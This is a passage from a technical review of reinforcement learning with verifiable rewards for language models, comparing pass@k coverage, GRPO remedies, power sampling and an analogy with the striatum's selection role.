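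The prompt works in the opposite direction, because only the trained model had used it during training. This probably matters most when attempts are few.

Results on small tests are very noisy. On AIME 2024, after training, the model tested by Yue and colleagues failed to solve four problems it had solved before, and it solved no new ones. If gains and losses were equally likely, four losses and no gains would happen one time in 16, so this test alone can't show that training reduced coverage. The case is stronger because the same pattern appears on many tests, although the tests share models and so aren't fully independent.

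*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) proposes a better statistical test, which compares the two models problem by problem and accounts for scores at different values of $k$ coming from the same samples. The paper treats a real crossing as a sign that training has moved success from some problems to others, not as proof of an upper limit on what the base model can learn.

### Why the hardest problems determine the end of the curve

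*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a useful way to see this. Let $G(p)$ be the share of problems that the trained model solves with probability $p$ or less, minus the same share for the base model. The difference between their pass@k scores is

$$\Delta_k = -k\int_0^1 (1-p)^{k-1}\,G(p)\,dp$$

This sum gives every success rate equal weight when the model has one attempt, but with 256 attempts, 92 per cent of the weight falls on success rates below 1 per cent. Pass@256 therefore depends almost entirely on how many problems a model nearly always fails.

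Raising the success rate on a problem from 20 to 90 per cent adds 70 points to its pass@1 but almost nothing to its pass@256, which was already practically 100 per cent. Lowering the success rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent takes only 0.9 points off pass@1, but pass@256 falls from 92 to 23 per cent. The training objective is the average success rate, which is pass@1, so an update that adds 10 points on one problem and loses 0.9 points on each of ten others improves it. We would therefore expect the objective itself to cause some loss of coverage, even if the algorithm works perfectly.

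The same paper examines when such a loss is unavoidable. It treats training as moving probability between solution strategies that many problems share. A strategy that earns less reward than average becomes rarer, so a problem that only such strategies can solve becomes harder. Under the paper's first assumption, at least one problem must become harder. For the curves to cross, the loss must also fall on the problems with the lowest success rates, which is the paper's second assumption. If every problem has a backup strategy that keeps it solvable, the trained model can stay ahead at every $k$. The proof shows that a trade-off can happen, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

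### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO has a further difficulty with hard problems. Its update for one problem, in simplified form, is proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $G$ is here the number of rollouts in the group, $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $y_i$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the change in the weights that would make that rollout more likely. If all the rollouts fail, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and so is the whole sum. Cai and colleagues call this a zero-advantage group, and built their curriculum to avoid it.

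The chance that all $G$ rollouts fail is $(1-p)^G$. For a problem with a success rate of 1 per cent and groups of 8, it is 92.3 per cent.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of solving it within 256 attempts | Groups of 8 with no success | Groups of 32 with no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 40% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 92% | 92.3% | 72.5% |
| 5% | over 99.9% | 66.3% | 19.4% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 43.0% | 3.4% |

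A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts will probably solve it at least once in an evaluation with 256 attempts, but it learns nothing from most of its training groups because they contain no correct answer. In the main experiment by Yue and colleagues, each training step used 128 of the 2,000 problems, with a group of 8 rollouts for each, so each problem came up about 29 times in 450 steps. At a 1 per cent success rate, only about 2 of those 29 groups would contain a correct answer. The very small models studied by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues needed about 35 such groups to have an even chance of learning a rare action.

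Larger groups should help, and Yue and colleagues tried groups of 32 rollouts instead of 8. Pass@128 improved a little, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They could run only 220 training steps with the larger groups, and the model's single-attempt accuracy was still improving when they stopped, so the test doesn't show how much a larger group size could help.

### Changing the starting probability

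Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much an output's starting probability matters. They chose a famous film line about life and a box of chocolates and changed how likely several base models were to produce it before any reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of each model on text that contained the line 20 per cent of the time, which made it more likely, and another copy to avoid it. They then rewarded all the versions for producing the line.

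| Model | Version | Before training on reward | After training on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | raised | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | original | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | original | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | raised | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | original | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | original | 0.31% | 0.71% |

All the versions with a lowered probability started at zero and stayed there. This is better evidence about cause than a comparison of different problems, because the same model succeeds or fails depending on its starting point. However, the extra training may have changed other things too.

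Clay and colleagues then replaced the pass-or-fail reward with partial credit for how closely the text resembled the line. Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8 per cent instead of 10, and Qwen2-1.5B about 7 per cent instead of 0.7. Qwen3-8B, which had never produced the line in 10,000 samples, still never did.

They repeated the test on one AIME 2025 problem, which is about pairs of whole numbers and has the answer 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9 per cent of attempts before training, 10.2 per cent after training with a pass-or-fail reward, and 92.2 per cent after training with partial credit. The version trained to avoid the answer stayed at zero with both rewards.

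Clay and colleagues conclude that a good enough reward can teach behaviour that the base model practically never shows, but their results support only the narrower claim that partial credit can make a rare success reliable. The original model already solved the AIME problem about 5 times in 128 attempts, and partial credit didn't work for any model that started at zero. The reward also gave the model a lot of help. A second language model checked each answer for five steps of the known solution, and the program gave 0.6 points for 118, the answer that comes from forgetting to remove a repeated pair. Because they tested the model on the same problem it practised on, the experiment is a useful demonstration of how rewards guide a search but doesn't show that a model can learn to solve new problems this way.

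### How solutions get lost

A group in which every attempt fails doesn't update the model, so it can explain why a rare solution doesn't become more common, but not why it becomes rarer. That decline must come from updates on other problems, which change the same weights.

In another experiment, Clay and colleagues trained a version of the open model OLMo 3 on 100 mathematics problems with random rewards. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86 to about 32 per cent in 400 steps, while its scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only 2 or 3 points. The same training improved the mathematics scores of a Qwen model that was already strong in mathematics. Training on a narrow set of problems seems to strengthen whatever the model tends to write, whether or not it is right.

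*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026), a single-author workshop paper from July, builds a theory of lost solutions on this idea. It divides the answers to each problem into two modes, one correct and one incorrect. With unlimited sampling, reward would make the correct mode more likely however rare it was, as in Wu and colleagues' ideal case. With groups of 8, a rare correct mode seldom appears. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems make the model more likely to give its usual answers, and the correct mode may disappear before reward has reinforced it enough.

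In the simplified version of the theory, there is a threshold. If the correct mode starts above it, the model ends up always right, and if it starts below, always wrong. Zhou sorts problems into four types by the base model's success rate per attempt:

- easily solved, above 60 per cent
- reachable, from 10 to 60 per cent
- boundary, from about 0.2 to 10 per cent
- out of reach, below about 0.2 per cent.

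Training should help with the first two types and can't do much harm on problems that are out of reach, because the base model rarely solves them. Under this theory, nearly all the lost coverage should therefore come from boundary problems.

Zhou's remedy, called per-problem base anchoring, follows from this. Before training on a problem, the program samples 8 answers from the original base model. If at least one is correct, it applies GRPO as usual. If none is, it replaces the reward update with a penalty that pulls the model back towards the base model on that problem. About 70 per cent of the problems get the penalty. The method is deliberately crude. With only 8 samples, a problem that the base model solves 5 per cent of the time has a 66 per cent chance of getting the penalty.

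Zhou trained a 7B Qwen model with ordinary GRPO and with anchoring, using three random seeds for each, and tested it on new olympiad-level problems. Ordinary GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.2 to an average of 25.1 per cent and lowered pass@256 from 69.1 to 68.3. With anchoring, pass@1 rose to 29.0 and pass@256 to 73.0. The gain over GRPO at pass@256 was between 4.6 and 4.8 points in every run. In a separate study of 3,000 problems, pass@256 on boundary problems fell by 39 points after ordinary training and rose by about 2 with anchoring.

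Single runs of some simpler alternatives help to show where the benefit comes from:

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, 1,000 steps | 25.0% | 68.4% |
| Stopped after 300 steps | 25.0% | 70.2% |
| Penalty on every problem | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| Penalty on a random 70% of problems | 22.4% | 69.7% |
| Risky problems left out of training | 26.7% | 70.5% |
| Penalty on risky problems only (anchoring) | 28.8% | 73.2% |

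Leaving out the risky problems produced over 40 per cent of the gain at 256 attempts, and stopping early produced over a third. So some of the loss came from too much training on unsuitable problems.

These numbers may be unreliable. Zhou's scores for the base model and the first GRPO run on the two main tests match those published by Yue and colleagues to the decimal, at both 1 and 256 attempts. Yet Zhou describes a run of 1,000 steps with 256 problems each, while the figures from Yue and colleagues come from 150 steps with 128 problems each. Two runs that different would be very unlikely to agree on all four GRPO scores. Zhou also reports about 654 lost boundary problems in one place and about 201 lost problems of all types in another, which can't both be right unless they use different units. The theory is plausible without these results, but the size of the benefit needs an independent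 replication.

### Two opposite remedies

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) instead attributes the loss of diversity to continued training on problems the model can already sometimes solve. Once the model's success rate on a problem reaches a few per cent, its pass@256 is already close to 100 per cent, so further training can't raise it. That training still narrows the model's range of answers, which reduces coverage on other problems. Training only on problems with no observed success raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered it, and the drop grew with the success rate.

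This is nearly the reverse of anchoring, which trains on problems that the base model sometimes solves and keeps the model unchanged on the others. Both methods reportedly beat the base model at 256 attempts. They may work for the same reason, since both remove a large share of the updates that make the model favor its usual answers more strongly. But they differ in which updates they remove, and comparing them on the same model and problems would show which account is more accurate.

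The evidence on a general penalty for moving away from the base model is also mixed. Yue and colleagues added a weak penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, and found a similar pass@1 but a much lower pass@128 than without it. Zhou applied a penalty 35 times as strong to every problem, which raised pass@256 by about 2 points and lowered pass@1 by about 1 point. Each result comes from a single set-up, so the strength of the penalty is only one possible reason for the difference.

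### Is the loss inherent?

The common recipe rewards the average success rate, uses small groups, and keeps training on problems the model can already solve, each of which would reduce coverage. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) sorts the proposed remedies into three families: rewarding varied outputs, training directly on pass@k, and changing the data or training schedule, such as by alternating reinforcement learning with supervised examples.

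Training on pass@k instead of single-attempt success changes which problems a model learns from most. It multiplies the benefit of a small rise in a problem's success rate $p$ by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. For $k = 256$, this factor is about 20 when the success rate is 1 per cent and less than 0.001 when it is 5 per cent. A model trained this way would concentrate on problems it almost never solves and ignore those it already solves one time in twenty. It would probably also score worse on a single attempt than a model trained in the usual way, so developers may not want it.

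A net loss of coverage therefore seems to come from the training method rather than from learning from reward itself. The loss grows with longer training, depends on which problems the model practises, and shrinks or reverses under several changes to the method. Losses on individual problems are probably harder to avoid, because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Even with the curriculum of Cai and colleagues, which extended coverage overall, one model no longer solved some problems it had solved before.

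## Whether the base model can match a trained one by sampling alone

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a base model, a better way of drawing answers from that model should work about as well as training it. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, reported that their method, power sampling, nearly does. It uses only the base model's own probabilities, on the assumption that more probable answers are more often right, and needs no verifier, training problems or trained model.

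### Sharpening whole answers

For a problem $x$, the power distribution gives each possible answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

where $\pi$ is the base model, $\alpha$ is a number above 1, and the sum runs over every possible answer. With $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

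Lowering the temperature to 1/4 also raises probabilities to the fourth power, but separately for each token, so the two methods aren't equivalent. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has to add 2 and 2. The model starts by planning 40 per cent of the time and by guessing 60 per cent. Planning leads to the right answer 95 per cent of the time, and guessing 55 per cent.

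| Answer | Base model | Temperature of 1/4 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then right | 38% | 16.5% | 54.8% |
| Plan, then wrong | 2% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Guess, then right | 33% | 57.7% | 31.2% |
| Guess, then wrong | 27% | 25.8% | 14.0% |
| Right in total | 71% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

Guessing is the more probable first step, so a low temperature makes it even more common. But guessing splits its probability between two answers, while planning puts nearly all of its probability on one. Planning and then answering correctly is therefore the most probable complete response, so the power distribution favours it.

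*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) proves a general version of this. Of two equally probable tokens, the power distribution favours the one whose probability is concentrated on fewer continuations. This improves accuracy only if the model's confident continuations tend to be correct.

### Rewriting an answer piece by piece

Nobody can compute the sum in the formula, because there are far too many possible answers. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from the 1950s that needs only the ratio of two answers' probabilities, in which the sum cancels out. Their version works like this:

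1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program either keeps the new version or returns to the old one.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, the model adds another block, up to a limit of 16 blocks.

The probability of keeping the new version $y'$ in place of the old version $y$ is

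$$A = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi(y')^{\alpha}}{\pi(y)^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{q(y \mid y')}{q(y' \mid y)}\right)$$

where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the chance of getting $y'$ by rewriting $y$. The second fraction corrects for the fact that some versions are easier to reach than others. If the model did its rewriting at the ordinary temperature of 1, the program would always keep a more probable version, and would keep one that was half as probable one time in eight. Keeping some less probable versions helps the program avoid getting stuck.

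Statisticians call each new version a proposal. Proposals come one at a time, as in the model by Herd and colleagues, in which the basal ganglia accept or reject plans. But here acceptance depends on how probable the text is, rather than on how often similar choices have earned a reward.

On MATH500, where the answers averaged 679 tokens, the method generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. With a fixed block size, the number of generated tokens grows with the square of the answer's length, so the method takes much more computation on long reasoning traces.

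### Scores against a trained model

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO on three small models, using MATH500, HumanEval (the 164 programming problems written to test Codex) and GPQA (198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). The GRPO models had trained only on mathematics.

| Model | Test | Base model | Temperature of 1/4 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
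| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
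| | GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved about 87 per cent of GRPO's gain with the two Qwen models. Lowering the temperature alone, which takes no extra compute, achieved more than half of GRPO's gain.

The wins over GRPO are less informative. The HumanEval comparison shows that training on mathematics carried over poorly to programming, but it doesn't show that sampling beats training on programming problems. GRPO barely improved Phi's mathematics and made its programming worse, so the trained Phi is a weak baseline. The two Qwen models also have identical base scores on HumanEval and GPQA, which could be a copying error.

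The results over many attempts are better evidence for sharpening. On MATH500, power sampling stayed ahead of GRPO with more than one attempt, and ahead of the base model until the two converged. Wu and colleagues' ideal case predicts this pattern, with no loss of coverage.

### Faster versions

In January 2026, Ji and colleagues found an exact relation between the power distribution and a low temperature. The probability of the next token $y_t$ under the power distribution is proportional to

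$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})^{\alpha} \cdot \zeta(y_t)$$

Low-temperature sampling uses only the first factor. The second, $\zeta$, is the sum of the probabilities of every way of finishing the answer after $y_t$, each raised to the power $\alpha$. In the arithmetic example, $\zeta$ is 0.81 for planning and 0.13 for guessing. Multiplying these by $0.4^4$ and $0.6^4$ gives planning its 55 per cent share.

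Ji and colleagues replace the repeated rewriting with an estimate of $\zeta$, for which the model writes eight continuations of each of the eight most probable candidates. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this cut the average time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22, and accuracy was 75.8 per cent instead of 74.8. A much simpler method, taking the most common final answer among 16 ordinary samples, scored 78.9 per cent in the same test, close to GRPO's score.

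They also applied their method to a DeepSeek model before and after GRPO training. The method raised the model's MATH500 score from 36.2 to 46.4 per cent before the training, but only from 49.2 to 50.2 per cent after it. We would expect this if training had already done much of the same sharpening.

In *Sample Where You Struggle* (June 2026), Guo, Guo and colleagues argue that the original algorithm wastes most of its computation. They found that uncertain tokens are rare and usually clustered, with long stretches between them where the next token is almost certain. Sharpening hardly affects those stretches. At a temperature of 1/4, a token with a probability of 99 per cent rises to almost 100, while one at 60 per cent rises to 84 if it has a single rival. The power distribution therefore differs from the base model's mainly at the few uncertain tokens.

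Their program skips blocks with no uncertain tokens, which made up 57 per cent of the blocks in the programming answers. In the other blocks, it starts most rewrites just before an uncertain token and compares five new versions at once. It ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original algorithm on the same software.

Targeting decision points clearly saves time, but there is less evidence that it improves accuracy. The paper's main scores for the new method are the best over four uncertainty thresholds. In eight repeated runs, the new method still beat the original algorithm on MATH500, but scored about the same on HumanEval and GPQA. Starting the rewrites at random positions made little difference on MATH500 and HumanEval, but lowered the GPQA score by 5 points at one threshold.

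### Harder problems and longer answers

Zhang and colleagues, who built the hybrid model that borrows tokens from a trained one, also tested Karan and Du's original algorithm. They used the same power and number of rewrites but allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens. On MATH500, power sampling raised the accuracy of three base models by 2.35 to 3.50 percentage points over ordinary sampling. This was 18 to 27 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning, and the trained models remained 10 or 11 points ahead.

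These gains look small beside Karan and Du's 25 points, partly because the baselines differ. Zhang and colleagues' baseline sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens the distribution somewhat. In Karan and Du's results, power sampling beat sampling at a temperature of 1/4 by 3 to 8 points on MATH500, which is much closer to Zhang and colleagues' gains.

With eight attempts per problem, the smallest Qwen model solved 400 of the 500 problems by power sampling and 408 by ordinary sampling. It solved two problems only by power sampling and ten only by ordinary sampling. The gain therefore came mostly from greater reliability on problems the model could already solve.

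On AIME, there was no consistent gain. Zhang and colleagues also compared greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token:

| Model and test | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| 8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| 4B, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
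| 8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

The trained models scored about 6 to 14 points higher than power sampling. Each of these tests has only 30 problems, so a difference of a few points means little, but the trained models were ahead in all four.

Power sampling also produced more broken responses. The share with no final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent. Repetition is a risk for this method because once a model starts to repeat itself, each further token tends to become very probable.

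Zhang and colleagues restricted power sampling to the positions where training was likely to change the model most, which is close to the idea behind the June method. The share of the 120 AIME problems solved within 16 attempts fell from 30.0 to 24.2 per cent.

This experiment can't separate two explanations. The power distribution may be a poor target for hard problems, or ten rewrites per block may be too few to reach it when answers are long.

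### Whether the samplers reach their target

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) examined the samplers separately from their target, the power distribution. They found that the samplers don't come close to it with a realistic amount of computing. With a high $\alpha$, Karan and Du's algorithm rarely kept a new version unless it was more probable than the old one, and then got stuck. Another method, Power-SMC, writes many drafts in parallel and periodically copies the more promising ones over the others. In one test, its 64 final drafts had only six distinct beginnings among them.

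If these methods only search for probable text, a cruder search should work as well. Talwar and colleagues sampled 16 drafts at a low temperature and, after every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, this search scored 70.0 per cent, against 70.6 for Power-SMC and 63.1 for low-temperature sampling alone. But on GPQA it did worse than low-temperature sampling.

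To test the target itself, they trained models to match the power distribution using only the base model's probabilities, without correct answers. They called the method Power-RLOO.

| Model | Test | Temperature of 1/4 | Power-SMC | Power-RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 63.1% | 70.6% | collapsed |
| | GPQA | 31.4% | 31.9% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 75.4% | 76.9% | 78.4% |
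| | GPQA | 35.1% | 35.8% | 41.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 41.7% | 46.6% | 43.6% |
| | GPQA | 29.4% | 28.0% | 29.2% |

Talwar and colleagues conclude that matching the power distribution improves on low-temperature sampling only when the starting model already suits the task. The clear gains were all on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The model that collapsed was the only true base model of the three. With only three models, this evidence is suggestive. The study also doesn't include a model trained on correct answers for comparison.

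The trained model collapsed into writing answers that were far too short because the power distribution gives more weight to answers with a high total probability, and every extra uncertain token lowers that probability. Suppose a model can either finish at once or first write a 100-token check, and at each token of the check it gives one option a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent. Under the base model, the probabilities of all possible versions of the check add up to 100 per cent, so including it doesn't lower the total probability. With $\alpha = 4$, their combined weight is multiplied by $(0.9^4 + 0.1^4)^{100}$, which is less than a billionth of a billionth.

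Reinforcement learning, by contrast, often makes answers longer. Karan and Du's samples were also slightly longer than the base model's, at 679 tokens compared with 600. Talwar and colleagues think the samplers avoid the collapse because they never reach their target.

With mild sharpening ($\alpha = 1.5$), the Instruct model solved more MATH500 problems over many attempts than it did without sharpening, but stronger sharpening reduced the number.

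### Probable answers and correct answers

Power sampling tests only one kind of sharpening, and the other kind uses reward. In Wu and colleagues' ideal case, training makes an answer's probability proportional to $\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the reward, so it multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, however improbable the answer was.

Tomihari and Sato point out that if the reward is instead the logarithm of the answer's probability under the base model, the formula becomes $\pi(y \mid x)^{1+\beta}$, which is the power distribution with $\alpha = 1 + \beta$. Power sampling therefore targets the model that reinforcement learning would produce if it rewarded confidence instead of correctness.

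Whether this improves accuracy depends on how closely confidence and correctness go together. For a small increase in $\alpha$, the rate of change in accuracy is

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\alpha}\big(r,\ \log \pi(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and both sides are computed under the power distribution. If correct answers tend to be more probable than wrong ones, accuracy rises. If they tend to be less probable, it falls. In Tomihari and Sato's experiments, the gains in accuracy depended on this match. They also trained models on answers drawn by power sampling, which could match or beat the sampler itself at a much lower cost per answer.

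Both kinds of sharpening start from the same base model and add no new answers, but a small change to the arithmetic example shows how far their results can differ. Suppose guessing gives the right answer only 10 per cent of the time, and the other numbers stay the same. The base model is then right 44 per cent of the time, but its most probable answer is a wrong guess, with a probability of 54 per cent. Power sampling with $\alpha = 4$ lowers accuracy to 20 per cent. If reward instead makes every correct answer 50 times as likely relative to the wrong ones, accuracy rises to 97.5 per cent.

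Power sampling can therefore fail even if training only sharpens. Its success on MATH500 suggests that the base model's probabilities track correctness fairly well on those problems, and the AIME results suggest that they track it poorly on harder ones.

A program that can check answers can also sharpen by reward without any training. It samples from the base model until it accepts an answer, accepting every correct answer and each wrong answer with probability 1/50. This produces exactly the ideal formula's distribution for $e^{\beta} = 50$. If the base model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, the program takes about 25 samples on average and returns a correct answer about half the time.

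Zhang and colleagues' 4B base model matched its trained counterpart on AIME when given a checker and 256 attempts per problem. Power sampling's failure on these problems therefore shows only that the base model's own probabilities were not enough to pick out the solutions, not that the model lacked them.

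## How far the striatum and reinforcement learning on language models are alike

When a base model writes hundreds of answers and a program picks out a correct one, the generator and the chooser are separate. The selection hypothesis describes the brain in the same way, where the cortex proposes and the basal ganglia choose. RLVR also needs a program that recognises correct answers, but only during training, and the training changes the model that writes the answers.

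| | Striatum, on the selection hypothesis | Language model trained by RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| What generates the options | Mostly the cortex, with the brainstem supplying innate movements | The language model, by sampling |
| What chooses among them | The basal ganglia, before the action takes effect | In training, a checker marks finished answers. In use, nothing does except the random draw of tokens |
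| What signal teaches | Dopamine: reward minus expected reward | The advantage: an answer's mark minus its group's average, divided by the standard deviation |
| Which connections change | Those from the cortex to the striatum | The weights that generate the answers |
| What remains without the chooser | The animal can still make the movements, but its learned preferences no longer affect them | The trained model works as before, and only restoring the old weights would undo the training |

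The middle column describes the strict version of the hypothesis. Evidence that the basal ganglia adjust movements gradually, or teach the cortex, makes several of its entries less clear-cut.

### Learning only from what has been tried

Written out, the two learning rules are nearly the same. *Action-modulated midbrain dopamine activity arises from distributed control policies* (2022) describes a version of the three-factor rule, in which a connection from the cortex to the striatum changes according to

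$$\Delta w \propto \delta\,(a-\mu)\,x$$

where $x$ and $\delta$ are the cortical cell's activity and the prediction error, as before, $a$ is the action the animal takes, and $\mu$ is the action it takes on average in that situation.

In a language model, the last layer gives each token $k$ a score by multiplying a list of weights $w_k$ by the model's current activations $h$, and then turns the scores into probabilities $\pi_k$. If the model writes token $y$ in an answer with advantage $A$, GRPO in its simplified form changes those weights by

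$$\Delta w_k \propto A\,\big([k=y]-\pi_k\big)\,h$$

where $[k=y]$ is 1 for the token the model wrote and 0 for every other token. Both rules multiply how well things went by how far the choice differed from the usual one, and then by the input. As a result, a successful answer hardly changes the tokens that the model was already sure of. If the model gave one token a probability of 99 per cent and another 10 per cent, the second gets 90 times as strong a push.

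The match is exact only for the last layer. Training the earlier layers relies on backpropagation, which passes the error backwards through the network to work out how much each weight contributed to it. *Thalamocortical contribution to solving credit assignment in neural systems* (Wang and Halassa, 2021) explains that the brain probably can't use basic backpropagation, because it would need return connections that mirror the forward ones and error signals that travel back without changing the cells' activity.

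The two systems are most alike in that reward can strengthen only what the generator has already produced. These rules change nothing when the cortex never proposes an action or when every response in a GRPO group fails, so the generator limits what either system can learn from reward.

But this is true of anything that learns by trial and error, so it isn't specific to the striatum and language models. The limit is also firmer for the striatum. On the strict hypothesis, no change in the striatum can make the cortex propose something new. In RLVR, reward changes the same weights that generate the answers, so rewarding one answer also changes the probability of answers the model has never sampled. This is how the very small models trained by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues learned to switch tools on an obstacle where they had never tried switching.

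The two also respond differently to repeated failure. If an animal expects a reward of 0.5, has a learning rate of 0.2, and gets nothing eight times in a row, its prediction error is −0.5 on the first failure and still about −0.1 on the eighth. Each failure therefore makes the action a little less attractive and the alternatives more likely to be chosen. A GRPO group of eight failures has no such effect, because the algorithm keeps no record of the model's past performance. Proximal policy optimization is closer to the animal in this respect, because it keeps a separate estimate of the expected reward.

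Dopamine also carries a signal that does not depend on reward. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports that dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum, in mice, reflects the difference between the action taken and the action predicted. This signal teaches the mice to repeat what they did before, which corresponds to the rule above with $\delta$ fixed at 1. Similarly, setting $A$ to 1 turns the language-model rule into ordinary training on text, which makes a model imitate its training text. The mice could not learn from reward through this signal alone, but alongside the reward prediction error it stored the habits that reward had favoured. RLVR has no such second signal, and the nearest counterpart is rejection fine-tuning.

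### One set of weights

When a separate chooser selects among a model's proposals, a bad preference can keep an option from being chosen, but the model can still propose it. In the hypothetical test with problems A and B, a chooser that had learned only about A would leave the base model's 2 per cent chance of solving B unchanged. RLVR can make the model lose its ability to solve B because it stores preferences in the same weights that generate the answers.

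If the generator and selector are separate, the generator has to produce several candidates every time. A base model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts needs 50 attempts on average to find a solution, even with a perfect checker. After successful training, the model may need only one or two. An animal escaping from a predator can't run through 50 plans, so a brain that relied on selection alone would need a generator that already makes good suggestions.

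A language model's shared weights also have no equivalent of the brain's separate loops for thought and movement. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) treats a model's reasoning tokens as "thought actions" and points out that they come from the same vocabulary as the answer tokens. Whether a token counts as thinking or answering depends only on what comes before it, and in practice a separate program has to find the answer in the text. This supports the idea, shared by Redgrave and colleagues, that choosing a thought can work like choosing a movement. But because the weights are shared, one reward changes both how the model reasons and how it answers.

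Training doesn't necessarily change the whole model, even though the generator and any chooser share weights. Venhoff and colleagues reproduced most of the gain from reinforcement learning with a few fixed directions. RLVR may therefore build something like a small chooser inside the generator. If so, both the brain and the model have a chooser, and they differ mainly in whether it can be removed cleanly.

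### The nearest counterpart of the striatum

Using a checking program to choose the best of $n$ answers looks most like the selection hypothesis, because the generator is unchanged and the program only picks among its answers. But the program applies a fixed rule and usually has access to the right answer, whereas the striatum has to evaluate a proposal before the outcome, using what it has learned from earlier rewards.

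The robot controller in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) comes closer. A model with frozen weights turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each decision, it produces two candidate movements from the same input but different random noise. A second network receives the current situation and each candidate, and predicts how likely the task is to succeed. The robot carries out the start of the higher-scoring movement unaltered, and then the process repeats. Like the striatum on Shipp's account, the second network receives both a bid and its context.

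The design also allows a useful control, which is to pick one of the two candidates at random. The robot's movements then follow exactly the same distribution as if the model had produced only one candidate, so any improvement over random choice must come from the scorer. Suppose 60 per cent of candidates would work and the two succeed or fail independently. Random choice succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and a perfect scorer succeeds 84 per cent of the time. In the remaining 16 per cent of cases both candidates fail, so no scorer can help.

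The trained model in Zhang and colleagues' hybrids supplies some of the words, so it isn't a pure selector. It is closer to the songbird's learning pathway, which corrects the song as the bird sings.

| Arrangement | Does the generator stay unchanged? | Has the chooser learned what succeeds? | Can the chooser add content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of $n$ answers with a checking program | Yes | No, it follows a fixed rule | No |
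| Frozen generator with a learned scorer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Base model with a trained model's tokens at disagreements | Yes | Yes, before the two are combined | Yes |
| RLVR | No | There is no separate chooser | Does not apply |

The frozen generator with a learned scorer is the closest match to the selection hypothesis, and RLVR is the furthest from it. RLVR does match a later stage of learning in the songbird, when the motor pathway has absorbed the correction and produces the corrected song without help. Which arrangement best represents the striatum therefore depends on which account of the basal ganglia is right and on the stage of learning.

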